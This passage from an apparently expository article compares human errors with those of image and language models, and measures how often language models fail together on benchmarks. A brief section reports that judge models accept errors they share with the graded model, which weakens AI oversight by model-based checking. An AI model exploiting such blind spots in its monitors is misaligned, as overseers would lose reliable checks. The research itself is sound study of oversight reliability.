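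These experiments also bear on whether several networks can check one another. A viewpoint article in Communications of the ACM argues that training the same type of network from different starting weights cannot greatly improve decisions, and that designers should combine networks with different structures, ideally ones whose failures are unrelated. The disagreements on ObjectNet suggest that even networks of the same type could catch some of each other's errors, but their agreement on ordinary photographs supports the article's warning that they would miss many.

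### People in unfamiliar conditions

People fail in unfamiliar conditions too, and some of these failures are widespread. Yin (1969), in *Looking at Upside-Down Faces*, found that turning pictures upside down made many things harder for people to recognise, especially faces. Thompson (1980) inverted the eyes and mouth in a photograph of Margaret Thatcher. The result looks grotesque the right way up but almost normal when the whole photograph is upside down.

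People's difficulty recognising inverted faces may come more from the task they learn than from the design of the brain. Dobs, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Behavioral signatures of face perception emerge in deep neural networks optimized for face recognition*, found that networks trained to recognise individual faces had the same difficulty, while networks trained for general object recognition did not. A network trained to distinguish car models did worse with inverted cars. People and networks can therefore share a failure mode if they learn the same skill from similarly limited experience.

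Pilots who fly into cloud without instrument training face a more dangerous change of conditions. The balance organs of the inner ear respond to changes in rotation, so the feeling of turning fades during a long, steady turn. Without a visible horizon, a pilot may believe the aircraft is level while it is banking and losing height. Pulling back on the controls to regain height then tightens the turn. *180-Degree Turn Experiment* (Bryan, Stonecipher and Aron, 1954) simulated these conditions for twenty pilots with no instrument training. All of them lost control, after three minutes on average, and nineteen entered a spiral dive.

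Experts can also do worse when the mix of cases changes. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of a breast screening service, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists from the service viewed the same mammograms in a session where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%. The frequency of disease therefore affected both these experts and the pneumonia network, but the network used the hospital as a clue to disease, while the radiologists were more likely to overlook cancers when they seldom encountered them.

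Radiologists can also miss things they have no reason to expect. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013), in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, inserted a picture of a gorilla into a lung scan and asked 24 radiologists to search for signs of cancer. Twenty did not report the gorilla.

There is some evidence that people's errors depend less on the exact kind of unfamiliarity than those of the 2018 networks did. Xu and colleagues found that the pattern of people's mistakes on distorted pictures depended much more on how difficult the pictures were than on the type of distortion. People's errors on moderately blurred pictures may therefore be a reasonable guide to their errors on pictures that are equally hard for another reason. However, only four people saw most of the distortions, and the result was less clear for the hardest pictures.

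Other human mistakes vary from person to person. The article in Communications of the ACM describes a woman who posted a photograph of a street demonstration and was horrified because she thought one man was carrying an assault rifle. She had apparently expected a gun because of recent news. Others who saw the photograph pointed out that it was raining and he was probably holding a closed umbrella, and she agreed at once. The article suggests building systems that gather more information when a network is unsure, much as people look again. This would not help when a shortcut makes the network confident.

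Pilots' disorientation and the difficulty of recognising inverted faces are well known partly because so many people experience them. A mistake that only one person makes rarely gets a name, so a list of famous human failures exaggerates how much people have in common. Researchers discovered many of these failures through experiments and accidents, as they do with networks, rather than predicting them from the structure of the brain.

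Discoveries about people remain useful for longer than discoveries about networks. The inner ear works much the same in each new generation of pilots, so instructors can keep teaching them to trust their instruments over their sense of balance. Engineers can be less sure that what they learn about one network will apply to its successor, because even retraining the same design with a new random seed can change how it responds to images from an unfamiliar camera.

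## Experiments on memory, reasoning and judgement

Psychologists often study errors in memory, reasoning and judgement with written questions, which researchers can also give to language models. How similar people and models look depends heavily on what counts as a similar error.

### Human errors that have names

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman identified many of the best-known cognitive biases. In a 1983 study, they described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. In one group of students, 85% chose the feminist bank teller. That answer is wrong because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people make this error because they judge probability by how well a description fits their picture of a type.

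Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. The argument "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers" sounds correct but is invalid, because cows also need water and are not flowers. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) found that people accepted 71% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions and only 10% of those with unbelievable ones.

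In *Human Error* (1990), the psychologist James Reason classified errors by what goes wrong. In a slip, someone has the right plan but does the wrong thing, such as pouring orange juice on their cereal. In a lapse, they forget a step. In a mistake, they do exactly what they intended, but the plan was wrong. The distinction helps in choosing a remedy. Connectors of different shapes can prevent a nurse from attaching the wrong tube, and a checklist can catch a forgotten step, but neither helps a doctor who has settled on the wrong diagnosis.

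These errors recur in many people under conditions that are easy to describe, which is why people can name and teach them. A lecturer can invent a new version of the Linda problem and expect most of the class to get it wrong. But the name describes a tendency in a group, so the lecturer cannot use it to predict which students will avoid the error.

Reason's categories are hard to apply to language models, because telling a slip from a mistake requires knowing what someone meant to do. Most experiments therefore compare answers. A person and a model can make errors equally often, fail on the same items, or make the same kind of error. A child and a computer program could get the same two subtractions wrong but make different kinds of error, for example if the child forgot to borrow and the program added the numbers.

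### One-word changes in everyday situations

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 language models short descriptions of everyday situations, each with a gap and two ways to fill it. In one, soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets either warmer or colder. People and models nearly always chose "warmer". When the soup was on the table, the intended answer was "colder", but both often still chose "warmer". Both did much better when they were told that the soup got colder after Ali turned on the stove and were asked where it must have been.

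The 433 questions covered 11 categories, including spills, movements and compass directions, and came in two formats. People answered 71% correctly. The model that matched them best, Google's Gemma 4 12B, averaged 61%. Across the 22 combinations of category and format, the correlation between its performance and people's was 0.89, where 1 is a perfect match. The match was weaker on individual questions, but in 15 of the 22 combinations the model predicted a person's answers about as well as the average of the other participants did. Each combination contained only about 20 questions, so the comparison could have missed a modest advantage for people.

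Irrelevant details had a large effect on people's answers. 79% of people said that coffee on the table would get colder after Ali turned on the stove, but fewer than 1% said so of stew. People were also twice as likely to think that an empty teapot would wet the table when knocked over as that an empty jar would. Gemma's answers shifted with the same details (correlation 0.40).

The answer about the stew may not be an error, because someone who hears that Ali turned on the stove may reasonably assume that Ali is about to heat the stew. In that case, people and models share an interpretation more than a failure of reasoning. Such an assumption does not explain the wrong answers about directions. A painting to the north of Ali is still to the north after Ali turns around, yet people correctly answered only 58% of questions about compass directions to nearby objects.

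Inattention does not explain most of the human errors. Studdiford and Lupyan tested a second group and repeated questions later in the session. People who had missed a question were about 3.8 times as likely to miss it again, and some defended their wrong answers in writing.

The models also resembled one another. On average across the 42 models with openly available weights, the same categories were easy or hard, and the same one-word changes caused errors. This is evidence that different networks fail in similar ways, although all of these are language models trained on broadly similar text. Stronger models resembled people less. DeepSeek-R1 answered 90% of the questions correctly and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered 87%, mainly because they avoided errors that people made. But DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, wrote more on questions that people found harder, so a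 question can be demanding for both even if only people get it wrong.

### Whether people and models find the same questions hard

Quizzes and word puzzles let researchers compare difficulty item by item, without limiting the answers to two options. In *The Shared Word* (2026), van Noord and Voors wrote Dutch puzzles in which three clues point to different meanings of one word. For example, "advocaat" can mean a lawyer or an alcoholic drink, and is also the surname of a football coach. Three people attempted each of the 200 test puzzles and were right 54% of the time. The table shows the percentage of puzzles that each of three models solved, grouped by how many of the three people solved them.

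| Model | No one | One person | Two people | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 21.3 | 33.3 | 41.5 | 55.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.4 | 50.0 | 68.6 | 78.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.5 | 90.4 | 93.4 | 95.3 |

Puzzles that more people solved were also easier for the models, partly because both find common words more easily. But GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model tested, solved nearly three-quarters of the puzzles that no person had solved. Someone who expected it to fail on the puzzles they found difficult would usually be wrong.

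The kinds of error differed too. Van Noord and Voors classified the errors of three models and one person. The person left 47 of 79 unsolved puzzles blank because no answer seemed good enough. Fietje 2 Instruct, a small Dutch model, almost always answered, and 41 of its 188 errors repeated words from a clue. Nearly half of GPT-5.6 Sol's 28 rejected answers fitted two of the three clues, a kind of error the person also made. It gave no answer seven times, but only because it reached its output limit. Models that reached this limit had mostly been going through the same candidates repeatedly.

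*Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025), a Japanese study by Sugiura, Yamada and colleagues, found features that made questions harder for models but hardly affected people. The study used 3,968 questions from a quiz app that records how often players are right. OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) got 3.4% of questions wrong when the answer had its own Wikipedia article and 12.7% when it did not. Players' error rates were almost equal, at 58.1% and 59.5%. Questions with numerical answers were also relatively hard for the model, perhaps because many required it to count things, such as the US states that have a coastline.

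The players could answer before they had seen the whole question, so their overall scores are not comparable with the model's, and the differences between types of question are more informative. When Sugiura and colleagues gave GPT-4o only the first half of each question, the gap remained. The model was correct on 78.1% of questions whose answer had an article and 61.7% of those whose answer did not. Newer models may have closed this gap, but the study shows that a model can have a predictable weakness that people would not discover from their own experience.

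### Sentences that mislead readers

"While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" is a garden-path sentence. Readers first think the man hunted the deer, then have to revise this when they reach "ran". Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, tested 31 models and a large group of people on four kinds of garden-path sentence and three other difficult structures. Each person read one sentence, a word at a time, and had five seconds to answer a question about it. On average, people were right 28.3% of the time. On sentences like the one about the deer, they were right 13.3% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing yes or no. Most had therefore misread the sentence in the same way, although the researchers also counted missing answers as wrong.

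Models came closest to human accuracy on garden-path sentences. At its low reasoning setting, GPT-5 answered 46.8% of these correctly, compared with 93.7% of the others, which included sentences with one clause nested inside another, such as "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat". Amouyal and colleagues conjecture that nested clauses strain human memory but are less of a problem for models, whereas garden-path sentences require readers to discard an interpretation they have already formed. The models also had the advantage of access to the whole sentence, while people could not look back.

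The researchers also wrote an easier version of each sentence, such as "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted". People did better on the easier versions. The weakest models did badly on both versions and the strongest did well on both, so models of medium strength came closest to the human pattern. However, the order of difficulty of the seven structures was more like the human order in larger models, and for OpenAI's o4-mini the rank correlation with people reached 0.93. A model can therefore make far fewer errors than people and still do worst on the same structures, although a ranking of only seven structures is a coarse measure.

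### The same error rate with different errors

Researchers can make a model fail as often as people do, but it may still fail in different ways. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (Wang, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 people with nine models on ten memory tasks. When asked to repeat a list of digits, people managed 6.88 digits on average, while every model could repeat all 20 digits of the longest lists.

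The researchers wanted models that could stand in for people, for instance to test whether students would remember a lesson. They measured resemblance by comparing the spread of people's scores with the spread of a model's:

resemblance = 1 − ∫ |F(t) − G(t)| dt

Here F(t) is the share of people who scored t or less, G(t) is the same for the model, and scores run from 0 to 1. The integral is the area between the two curves. If it is 0, people and the model got each score equally often. But this measure does not reflect which lists they failed on or what they said instead.

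Wang and colleagues tried to make the models more forgetful. Telling them to imitate people with limited memory had little effect on most scores. When these models made errors on the digit task, 87% of their wrong answers had the right number of digits, compared with 55% of people's. The models often repeated the whole list with one or two wrong digits in the middle, but people rarely did this. Another method made models summarise what they had read in four short notes and answer from those alone. It brought scores closer to people's, but the models then often recalled only the start of a list. Neither method reproduced the human pattern of errors. After one wrong digit, the next was also wrong 71.2% of the time for people, 56.1% for models told to imitate them and 94.1% for models using the notes.

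A model damaged with random noise tended to fail on the same pictures as patients with aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke, but it made different kinds of error. In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) added the noise to the weights of LLaVA 1.6, a model that can name pictures, and compared its answers for 175 pictures with those of 88 patients.

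The researchers sorted responses into eight categories, including correct answers. In six, patients and the model tended to give that type of response to the same pictures, with correlations of 0.32 to 0.50. One of the six was confusing related meanings, such as "dog" for "cat". The two exceptions were real words that sound like the right one, such as "mat" for "cat", and invented words unrelated to it. Yang and colleagues had predicted both exceptions, because the model produces pieces of written text and has no stage for assembling a word's sounds.

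Before the model was damaged, the difficulty of each picture for the model correlated only weakly with its difficulty for the patients (0.134). After the damage, the order of difficulty was similar, and "stethoscope" and "microscope" were hard for both. But excluding pictures that drew no response, the patients' most frequent type of error for a picture never matched the model's. A therapist could use the damaged model to guess which words would be difficult, but not what a patient would say instead.

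### The same kind of error on different problems

LeGris and colleagues found the opposite pattern in coloured-grid puzzles. People and reasoning models made similar kinds of error but tended to fail on different puzzles. The most common error in both groups was to base a choice on the wrong feature, for example by colouring the rightmost shape red when the rule was to colour the least common one. This accounted for 45% of the human errors that the researchers could reproduce, and for 43% to 64% of the models' errors.

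Across puzzles, people's success rates had a correlation of only 0.30 to 0.34 with a model's. The correlation between model set-ups was 0.49 to 0.82, so the models resembled each other more than they resembled people. But the study tested only two models, one of them at three levels of reasoning effort, so these figures are weak evidence of how much models vary in general.

People also favoured the earlier examples. In one set of puzzles, when their rule fitted only some of the examples, it fitted those at the start 41% of the time and those at the end 17% of the time. They may have formed a rule from the first examples and stopped checking. Only one of the four model set-ups clearly showed the same preference, and it was weaker, at 36% against 22%.

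The researchers then trained programs to tell human errors from the models' errors by how each incorrect rule differed from the correct one. The programs succeeded only moderately, and they did not reliably beat chance for the two model set-ups that solved more puzzles than people did. Models that make fewer errors than people can therefore still make similar kinds of errors. However, the programs used only simple features of each rule, so they may have missed finer differences.

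### Whether models have already seen the questions

The Linda problem appears in many textbooks and articles, usually with the right answer. A model trained on those texts could repeat that answer and appear unbiased, or repeat the well-known wrong answer and appear to share the human bias. Performance on famous questions is therefore poor evidence of how a model handles new ones.

Remembered answers cannot explain all of models' human-like errors, because some also occur on newly written questions. Lampinen and colleagues wrote new logic problems for *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024) and found that models, like people, reasoned more accurately when the content matched expectations. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) wrote new trick questions with tempting wrong answers. Earlier models often gave those answers, but the ChatGPT models of the time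 mostly avoided them. Studdiford and Lupyan's everyday situations were also new, and the models they tested still shared many of people's errors. The similarity remained after the researchers allowed for how common the word sequences were and how predictable the text was to GPT-2, an older model.

Exposure can still distort other comparisons. The grid puzzles have long been public, and a model that had memorised some of them would find those easy even if people found them hard, which would make models and people seem less alike. The Dutch puzzles were new, but their clues came from Wikipedia. Van Noord and Voors found that a simple keyword search of the source descriptions picked the right word from 2,087 candidates 69% of the time. Wikipedia text could therefore help a model considerably, although the best open-weights model solved only 39.3% of the puzzles.

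Testing a model on new questions does not rule out every effect of the training data. A model trained on many discussions of the Linda problem may have learned the general pattern and may apply it to a new character. A stricter test would be to train two copies of a model, one of them without any text about the bias, and give both the same new questions.

### Two explanations for the resemblance

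Models may make human-like errors because they learn from human writing, which contains people's faulty arguments and assumptions, such as the idea that stew belongs on a stove. Alternatively, people and models may fail alike because a task makes similar demands on any system that attempts it. For instance, finding a rule that fits every example takes more work than finding one that fits most of them, so any solver that stops early will tend to end up with a partial rule.

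The memory experiments show that models trained on human text do not acquire every human limitation. People can hold only about seven digits in mind, but the models recall 20 without difficulty. Wang and colleagues brought GPT-5.4's performance closer to people's by showing it five participants' results on the same task, but results from a different memory task hardly helped.

The grid puzzles provide more direct evidence for similar demands. LeGris and colleagues varied how much one model reasoned before answering, without changing its training, and found that it simplified more when it reasoned less. After the researchers allowed for their method's tendency to shorten rules, the rules behind the model's errors were 29% shorter than the correct ones at the lowest reasoning effort and 19% shorter at the highest.

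Studdiford and Lupyan looked inside models for the source of the resemblance. They tested whether each attention head, a component of a transformer that carries out attention, responded more to a detail that should not matter, such as painting or mountain, or to a relation that decides the answer, such as north or south. Switching off the heads most sensitive to irrelevant details made the model's answers much less like people's. Switching off those most sensitive to the deciding relations had less effect than switching off heads at random. The human-like answers therefore depended on processing concrete details. Models could have learned to rely on these details either from how people describe things or because such details are usually informative. The researchers favour the view that relying on details suits everyday problems. They could not run the same test on people.

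Researchers could separate the two explanations by training a network only on records from a simulated kitchen, with no human writing. If the network still expected the stew on the table to get warmer, human text could not be the cause. If the error disappeared, that would point to human text, provided that the simulated kitchen was as varied as the situations people write about. The networks that had trouble with upside-down faces already show that a human-like error can arise without human text, because they learned from photographs.

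How far knowledge of human error can help predict the failures of future models depends on why current models make similar errors. Errors that come from the demands of a task should recur in networks trained in other ways, as long as those networks work under similar limits. If models learned the errors from human text, they could disappear when developers change the training data, and any new errors that replace them may not resemble human ones.

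## Large-scale measurements of language models failing together

Public leaderboards rank language models on standard tests, and some publish every model's answer to every question. Researchers have used these records and their own tests to measure how often models fail together. Language models share many more errors than chance would produce, even when they come from different companies. It is much less clear whether models share more errors than people do.

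### How often models choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed models' answers from two leaderboards. Hugging Face's leaderboard covered 12,032 multiple-choice questions, most with ten options, and Stanford University's HELM covered 14,042 questions with four options. For each pair of models, the researchers took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer. The chance rate is how often this would happen if each model picked at random among the wrong options.

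| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Same wrong answer, by chance | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Same wrong answer, observed | 42.3% | 60.0% |
| Pairs of models above the chance rate | 100% | 97.5% |

On the Hugging Face questions, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for two models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for two with the same base architecture, other things being equal. These connections explain little of the overall level of agreement. The researchers still estimate about 40% agreement for two models of average accuracy that share neither a company nor a base architecture.

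Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average also agreed more often, by about 5 points on the Hugging Face questions and almost 14 points on HELM.

Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Such a close match may mean that the models have a common origin. If so, counting companies would overstate the number of separate systems.

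Shared judgements can also affect people who never use a model. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions, then simulated employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would get no interview anywhere. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so not all of the rejections were necessarily mistakes.

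### Similarity rises with accuracy

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adapted error consistency so that different wrong answers count as disagreement. They call the result chance adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA, and it keeps the same form:

CAPA = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

A language model gives each option a probability. For one question, the observed agreement is the chance that two models would pick the same option if each chose according to its probabilities:

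Σ p1(o) × p2(o),

where p1(o) and p2(o) are the probabilities that the two models give to option o. CAPA uses the average of this over all questions. If every question has k options, the expected agreement is

a1·a2 + (1 − a1)(1 − a2) / (k − 1),

where a1 and a2 are the average probabilities that the two models give to the right answer. The division by k − 1 reflects the chance that two wrong answers happen to be the same.

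Suppose two models are always certain of their answers and each gets 70% of a set of four-option questions right. Their expected agreement is 0.49 + 0.09/3 = 0.52. If they give the same answer to 76% of the questions, CAPA is 0.24/0.48, or 0.5.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. CAPA rose with accuracy on both tests they used. The rise was steeper among instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow users' instructions. The researchers suggest that developers may have used similar examples for this training.

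Goel and colleagues also tested whether a different architecture reduces the similarity. The developer of the Falcon models had released a transformer and a model called Mamba, which replaces attention with a running summary of the text. They compared both with two transformers from other developers, Llama and Mistral. The table gives CAPA before and after instruction tuning.

| Pair | Before | After |
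|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer | 0.062 | 0.111 |
| Falcon Mamba and Llama | 0.017 | 0.067 |
| Falcon Mamba and Mistral | 0.011 | 0.058 |
| Falcon transformer and Llama | 0.042 | 0.173 |
| Falcon transformer and Mistral | 0.024 | 0.158 |

Goel and colleagues concluded that architecture may matter less than training data and tuning. The results support this, since the two Falcon models were the most similar pair before tuning, despite their different architectures, and tuning made every pair more similar.

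But the results also lend some support to the argument from varied designs. Falcon's Mamba was less than half as similar to Llama and Mistral as Falcon's transformer was, both before and after tuning. The test cannot show how much of this gap is due to architecture, because it involved only one Mamba design and the two Falcon models may differ in other ways.

When one model grades another's answers, similar errors can distort the evaluation, because a judge that makes the same mistake will accept it as correct. In one case, Qwen2.5-72B, acting as judge, accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller model by the same developer and 67% of the answers from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller model was right 41% of the time and Llama 51%.

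### Pairs of models and whole pools

Someone who combines several models needs to know how often all of them are wrong on the same item, and comparing models two at a time does not show this. Pairwise error correlation (ρ) measures how strongly two models' errors are correlated. It is 0 if the errors are uncorrelated and 1 if the models are wrong on exactly the same items, and researchers usually average it over all pairs. The co-failure rate (β) is the share of items on which every model in a pool is wrong. A method that selects one of the models' answers can be right on at most 1 − β of the items.

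Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proved that ρ does not determine β once a pool has three or more models. Imagine three models, X, Y and Z, and a test divided into four equal parts:

| | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Part 4 | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pool | none wrong | X and Y wrong | X and Z wrong | Y and Z wrong | 0% |
| Second pool | all wrong | only X wrong | only Y wrong | only Z wrong | 25% |

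In both pools, each model is wrong on half of the items and any two are wrong together on a quarter, as they would be if their errors were unrelated, so ρ is 0 for every pair. If all three models erred independently, the eight combinations of right and wrong would be equally common, and β would be 12.5%. A ρ of 0 is therefore compatible with a β of 0%, 12.5% or 25%.

A low β does not guarantee that combining models will work. If each question has two possible answers, a majority vote would be wrong on 75% of the items in the first pool, because two wrong models would outvote the third, but on only 25% in the second.

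### How often every model fails

Chen measured β for 67 models from 21 providers, ranging from small open models to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some were much newer than the models Kim and colleagues had studied. On 330 problems from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, all 67 models failed on 17, so β was 5.2%. A calculation based on the average correlation between pairs predicted 2.1%, or about seven problems, and one using each pair's own correlation predicted 2.3%, or about eight.

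The size of this gap depends on how one calculates ρ. An earlier version of Chen's analysis used the ordinary correlation between models' right and wrong results, which averaged 0.53, and predicted a β of 0.16%, so the observed rate appeared to be 32 times the predicted rate. The corrected analysis estimates the correlation between models' underlying tendencies to fail, which averaged 0.78, and puts the ratio at about 2.5, with a 90% interval of 1.7 to 3.4.

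A simple model shows how such a gap can arise. Suppose that every model fails on a share π of the problems and that on the rest each of m models errs independently with probability a. Then

β = π + (1 − π) × aᵐ.

If π is 5% and a is 20%, two models fail together on 8.8% of problems and four on about 5.2%. Adding more models can hardly reduce β further, because it never falls below 5%. Chen's predictions from pairwise correlations have no such minimum, so they should fall further short as the pool grows. In the MATH-500 data, the prediction was accurate for two models, but for all 67 the observed rate was about 2.5 times the prediction. Engineers use the term common-mode failure when one shared cause makes several supposedly separate components fail.

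Chen found joint failures on other tests as well:

| Test | Models | Questions | All models wrong | β (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 67 | 330 | 17 | 5.2% (3.0–8.1) |
| Harder mathematics | 67 | 298 | 13 | 4.4% (2.3–7.3) |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 63 | 5 | 7.9% (2.6–17.6) |
| Graduate-level science, free answers | 18 | 79 | 10 | 12.7% (6.2–22.0) |
| Graduate-level science, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 0 | 0% (up to about 3) |

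Adding a model to a pool can lower β but never raise it, so a pool of 18 models will tend to have a higher β than a pool of 67 on the same questions. The rows are therefore not a ranking of subjects.

Choosing models from different companies makes little difference. Among 15 recent models that answered hard multiple-choice questions, ρ averaged 0.40 between models from the same company and 0.38 between models from different companies. But different models still vary more than repeated answers from one model do. Chen found that ρ was 0.42 between six models of similar accuracy and 0.80 between repeated answers from the best of them. Combining answers from three different models was about 2.7 percentage points more accurate, on average, than combining three from the same model.

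### Differences that go with fewer shared failures

Some differences between models predict better than others whether the models will fail together. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared differences in meaning with differences in patterns of text. They measured both for each pair of 38 models, using the models' repeated answers to 100 open-ended prompts.

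To compare patterns, they used a file compressor, a program that shortens text by exploiting repetition. Let C(x) and C(y) be the compressed lengths of two texts, and C(xy) the compressed length of the two joined together. The distance between the texts is

[C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)] / the larger of C(x) and C(y).

If the texts compress to 100 and 120 units separately and 150 together, the distance is 50/120, or about 0.42. If they had no patterns in common, the joint length would be about 220 and the distance 1. Tieman and Markou repeated the calculation with each text shuffled so they could remove differences due only to how often each character appeared.

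They then gave the models ten other tests and measured how often each pair made the same wrong choice, after correcting for chance. Pairs that differed more in their text patterns shared fewer failures, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy and differences in meaning. The average rank correlation was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122), and the correlation was negative on all ten tests. Differences in meaning showed no clear link with shared failure once the researchers controlled for accuracy.

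A correlation of −0.216 is too weak to predict much about any particular pair. Across the group, however, the pairs with the most different text patterns showed only about half as much excess agreement as those with the most similar ones. The compressor may be detecting habits of wording that come from similar training, but the study does not identify the cause. Someone choosing models to check one another could still use the compression measure as a rough guide, but two models whose answers differ in meaning may still fail on the same questions.

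### A vote among fifteen models

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. When models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. That average may include questions that only one or two models missed, where high agreement is more likely, so it is hard to compare with the pairwise rates that Kim and colleagues reported.

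On average, the 15 models were right about 75% of the time. If their errors had been unrelated, a majority vote would have been right on about 98% of the questions. The actual vote was right on 84.3%, which is lower than the 90.5% scored by the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, so on about 14% of them the vote was wrong even though at least one model was right.

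Manrique and colleagues also grouped the models by how often they gave the same answers, right or wrong. Models of similar accuracy tended to group together, whichever company made them. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, was closer to Gemini than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The grouping is weak evidence that the models make similar errors, because raw agreement depends heavily on accuracy.

### Whether the tests create the agreement

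A faulty question can make models appear to share a weakness. All 15 models missed five of the Colombian questions, but Manrique and colleagues attributed only two of these failures to the models, which tended to overlook answers such as "both" or "none of the above". Of the other three questions, one depended on a document that the models had not received, one was ambiguous and one concerned a disputed legal doctrine. Another question, which 14 models missed, had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

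Wrong answer keys could even produce the link between accuracy and agreement. When the key is wrong, all the models that give the correct answer appear to make the same mistake, and this happens most often to accurate models. Suppose two strong models disagree with the key on the same 10% of a test's questions, and the key is wrong on 3% of the questions. Then 30% of their apparent shared errors could be correct answers.

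Goel and colleagues' results are some evidence that wrong answer keys are not the main cause. Questions with wrong keys should be most common among those that the fewest models appear to get right, yet models were only slightly more similar on the hardest questions. But that check averaged over models of all abilities, so it could have missed an effect limited to the strongest. Wrong keys could also matter for Chen's result on MATH-500, where about ten of them would be enough to explain the excess of joint failures. They are a less likely explanation on the programming test, because Chen kept only problems for which the grading program accepted a known correct solution, and all 18 models still failed on five of the 63.

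Even when the answer key is correct, one wrong option may be much more plausible than the others. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers may be closer to correct. Random choice is then too low a baseline, since models could agree because they find the same option plausible, without sharing any other weakness. Tieman and Markou correct for this by measuring, for each question, how often the wrong answers of the other 36 models coincided. Agreement still exceeded this higher baseline on average, even among the pairs with the most different text patterns. Part of the remaining excess may come from questions that are hard for every model, because the correction uses each model's overall error rate. But the correction may also remove too much, because it treats a real shared failure as chance if models choose the same option after learning the same misconception.

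Multiple-choice questions can also hide shared failures. If 18 models guess independently among four options, at least one will be right about 99.4% of the time. Chen removed the options from a set of graduate-level science questions and asked models to answer in their own words. No multiple-choice question had been missed by every model, but ten of the 79 free-answer questions were.

The pool that gave free answers was smaller than the other and more likely to fail as a whole. The number of joint failures also depended on how the verdicts of the five language models that marked the answers were combined. There were 19 if all five had to accept an answer and three if one was enough. Joint failures therefore occurred under every marking rule, but their frequency is uncertain. The models may not have made the same mistake in these cases, because β also counts joint failures in which their wrong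 answers differed.

Overlapping training data may cause shared errors, but that would not make the errors spurious. Anyone who combines today's models will face them regardless of cause. The overlap does limit what researchers can conclude from these studies about model design. Models with different architectures might fail in more varied ways if they were also trained on different data. Leaderboard data cannot be used to test this, because it covers only models that developers chose to build, mostly transformers trained on similar text.

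Small counts are a problem mainly for β, since five or even 17 joint failures leave wide margins of error. Chen's study is also a preprint by a single author. Kim and colleagues have far more data, with more than 60,000 pairs of models from Hugging Face alone. Each model belongs to 348 of these pairs, so the pairs are not independent, and the estimated effects of company and architecture may be less precise than they would be with that many independent pairs. This hardly weakens the main finding, because every pair exceeded the chance rate.

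### The missing comparison with people

These studies do not compare people with each other, so they do not show whether models or people vary more. Agreement of 42% is well above chance, but it could be high or low by human standards. Writers of multiple-choice tests often base the wrong options on common student mistakes, so people who err may also tend to choose the same wrong option.

The 2020 comparison of image networks included people, and the networks shared more errors than the people did. Kim and colleagues report that a study of creative tasks, *We're different, we're the same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025), found that language models' responses resembled one another much more than people's did. This is evidence against the idea that varied designs make models more varied than people. However, creative tasks usually have no single right answer, so similar responses do not show that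 models make similar errors.

Broad knowledge tests would make the comparison hard to interpret. A lawyer and a doctor would miss different questions on a test covering both fields, while most language models have learned from texts about both. People's answers might therefore vary more than models' answers because of their education rather than differences between their brains. A test within one profession would reduce this problem. Researchers could give the Colombian questions to practising lawyers, then compare how often two lawyers and two equally accurate models choose the same wrong option.

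Even that would measure only how much errors overlap. A group of models could share most of its errors and still make a wider range of rare ones than a group of people. Researchers would therefore also have to sort the errors by kind, as some did for the grid puzzles and picture naming.

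## Studies of whether failures can be predicted

Researchers have studied whether lay people can predict a model's errors, whether a program trained on thousands of the model's earlier answers can, and whether the model itself gives any sign when it is likely to be wrong. These are separate questions because the program may predict a failure that surprises a user.

### What people infer from one answer

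Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked people to estimate the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly. Participants then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks.

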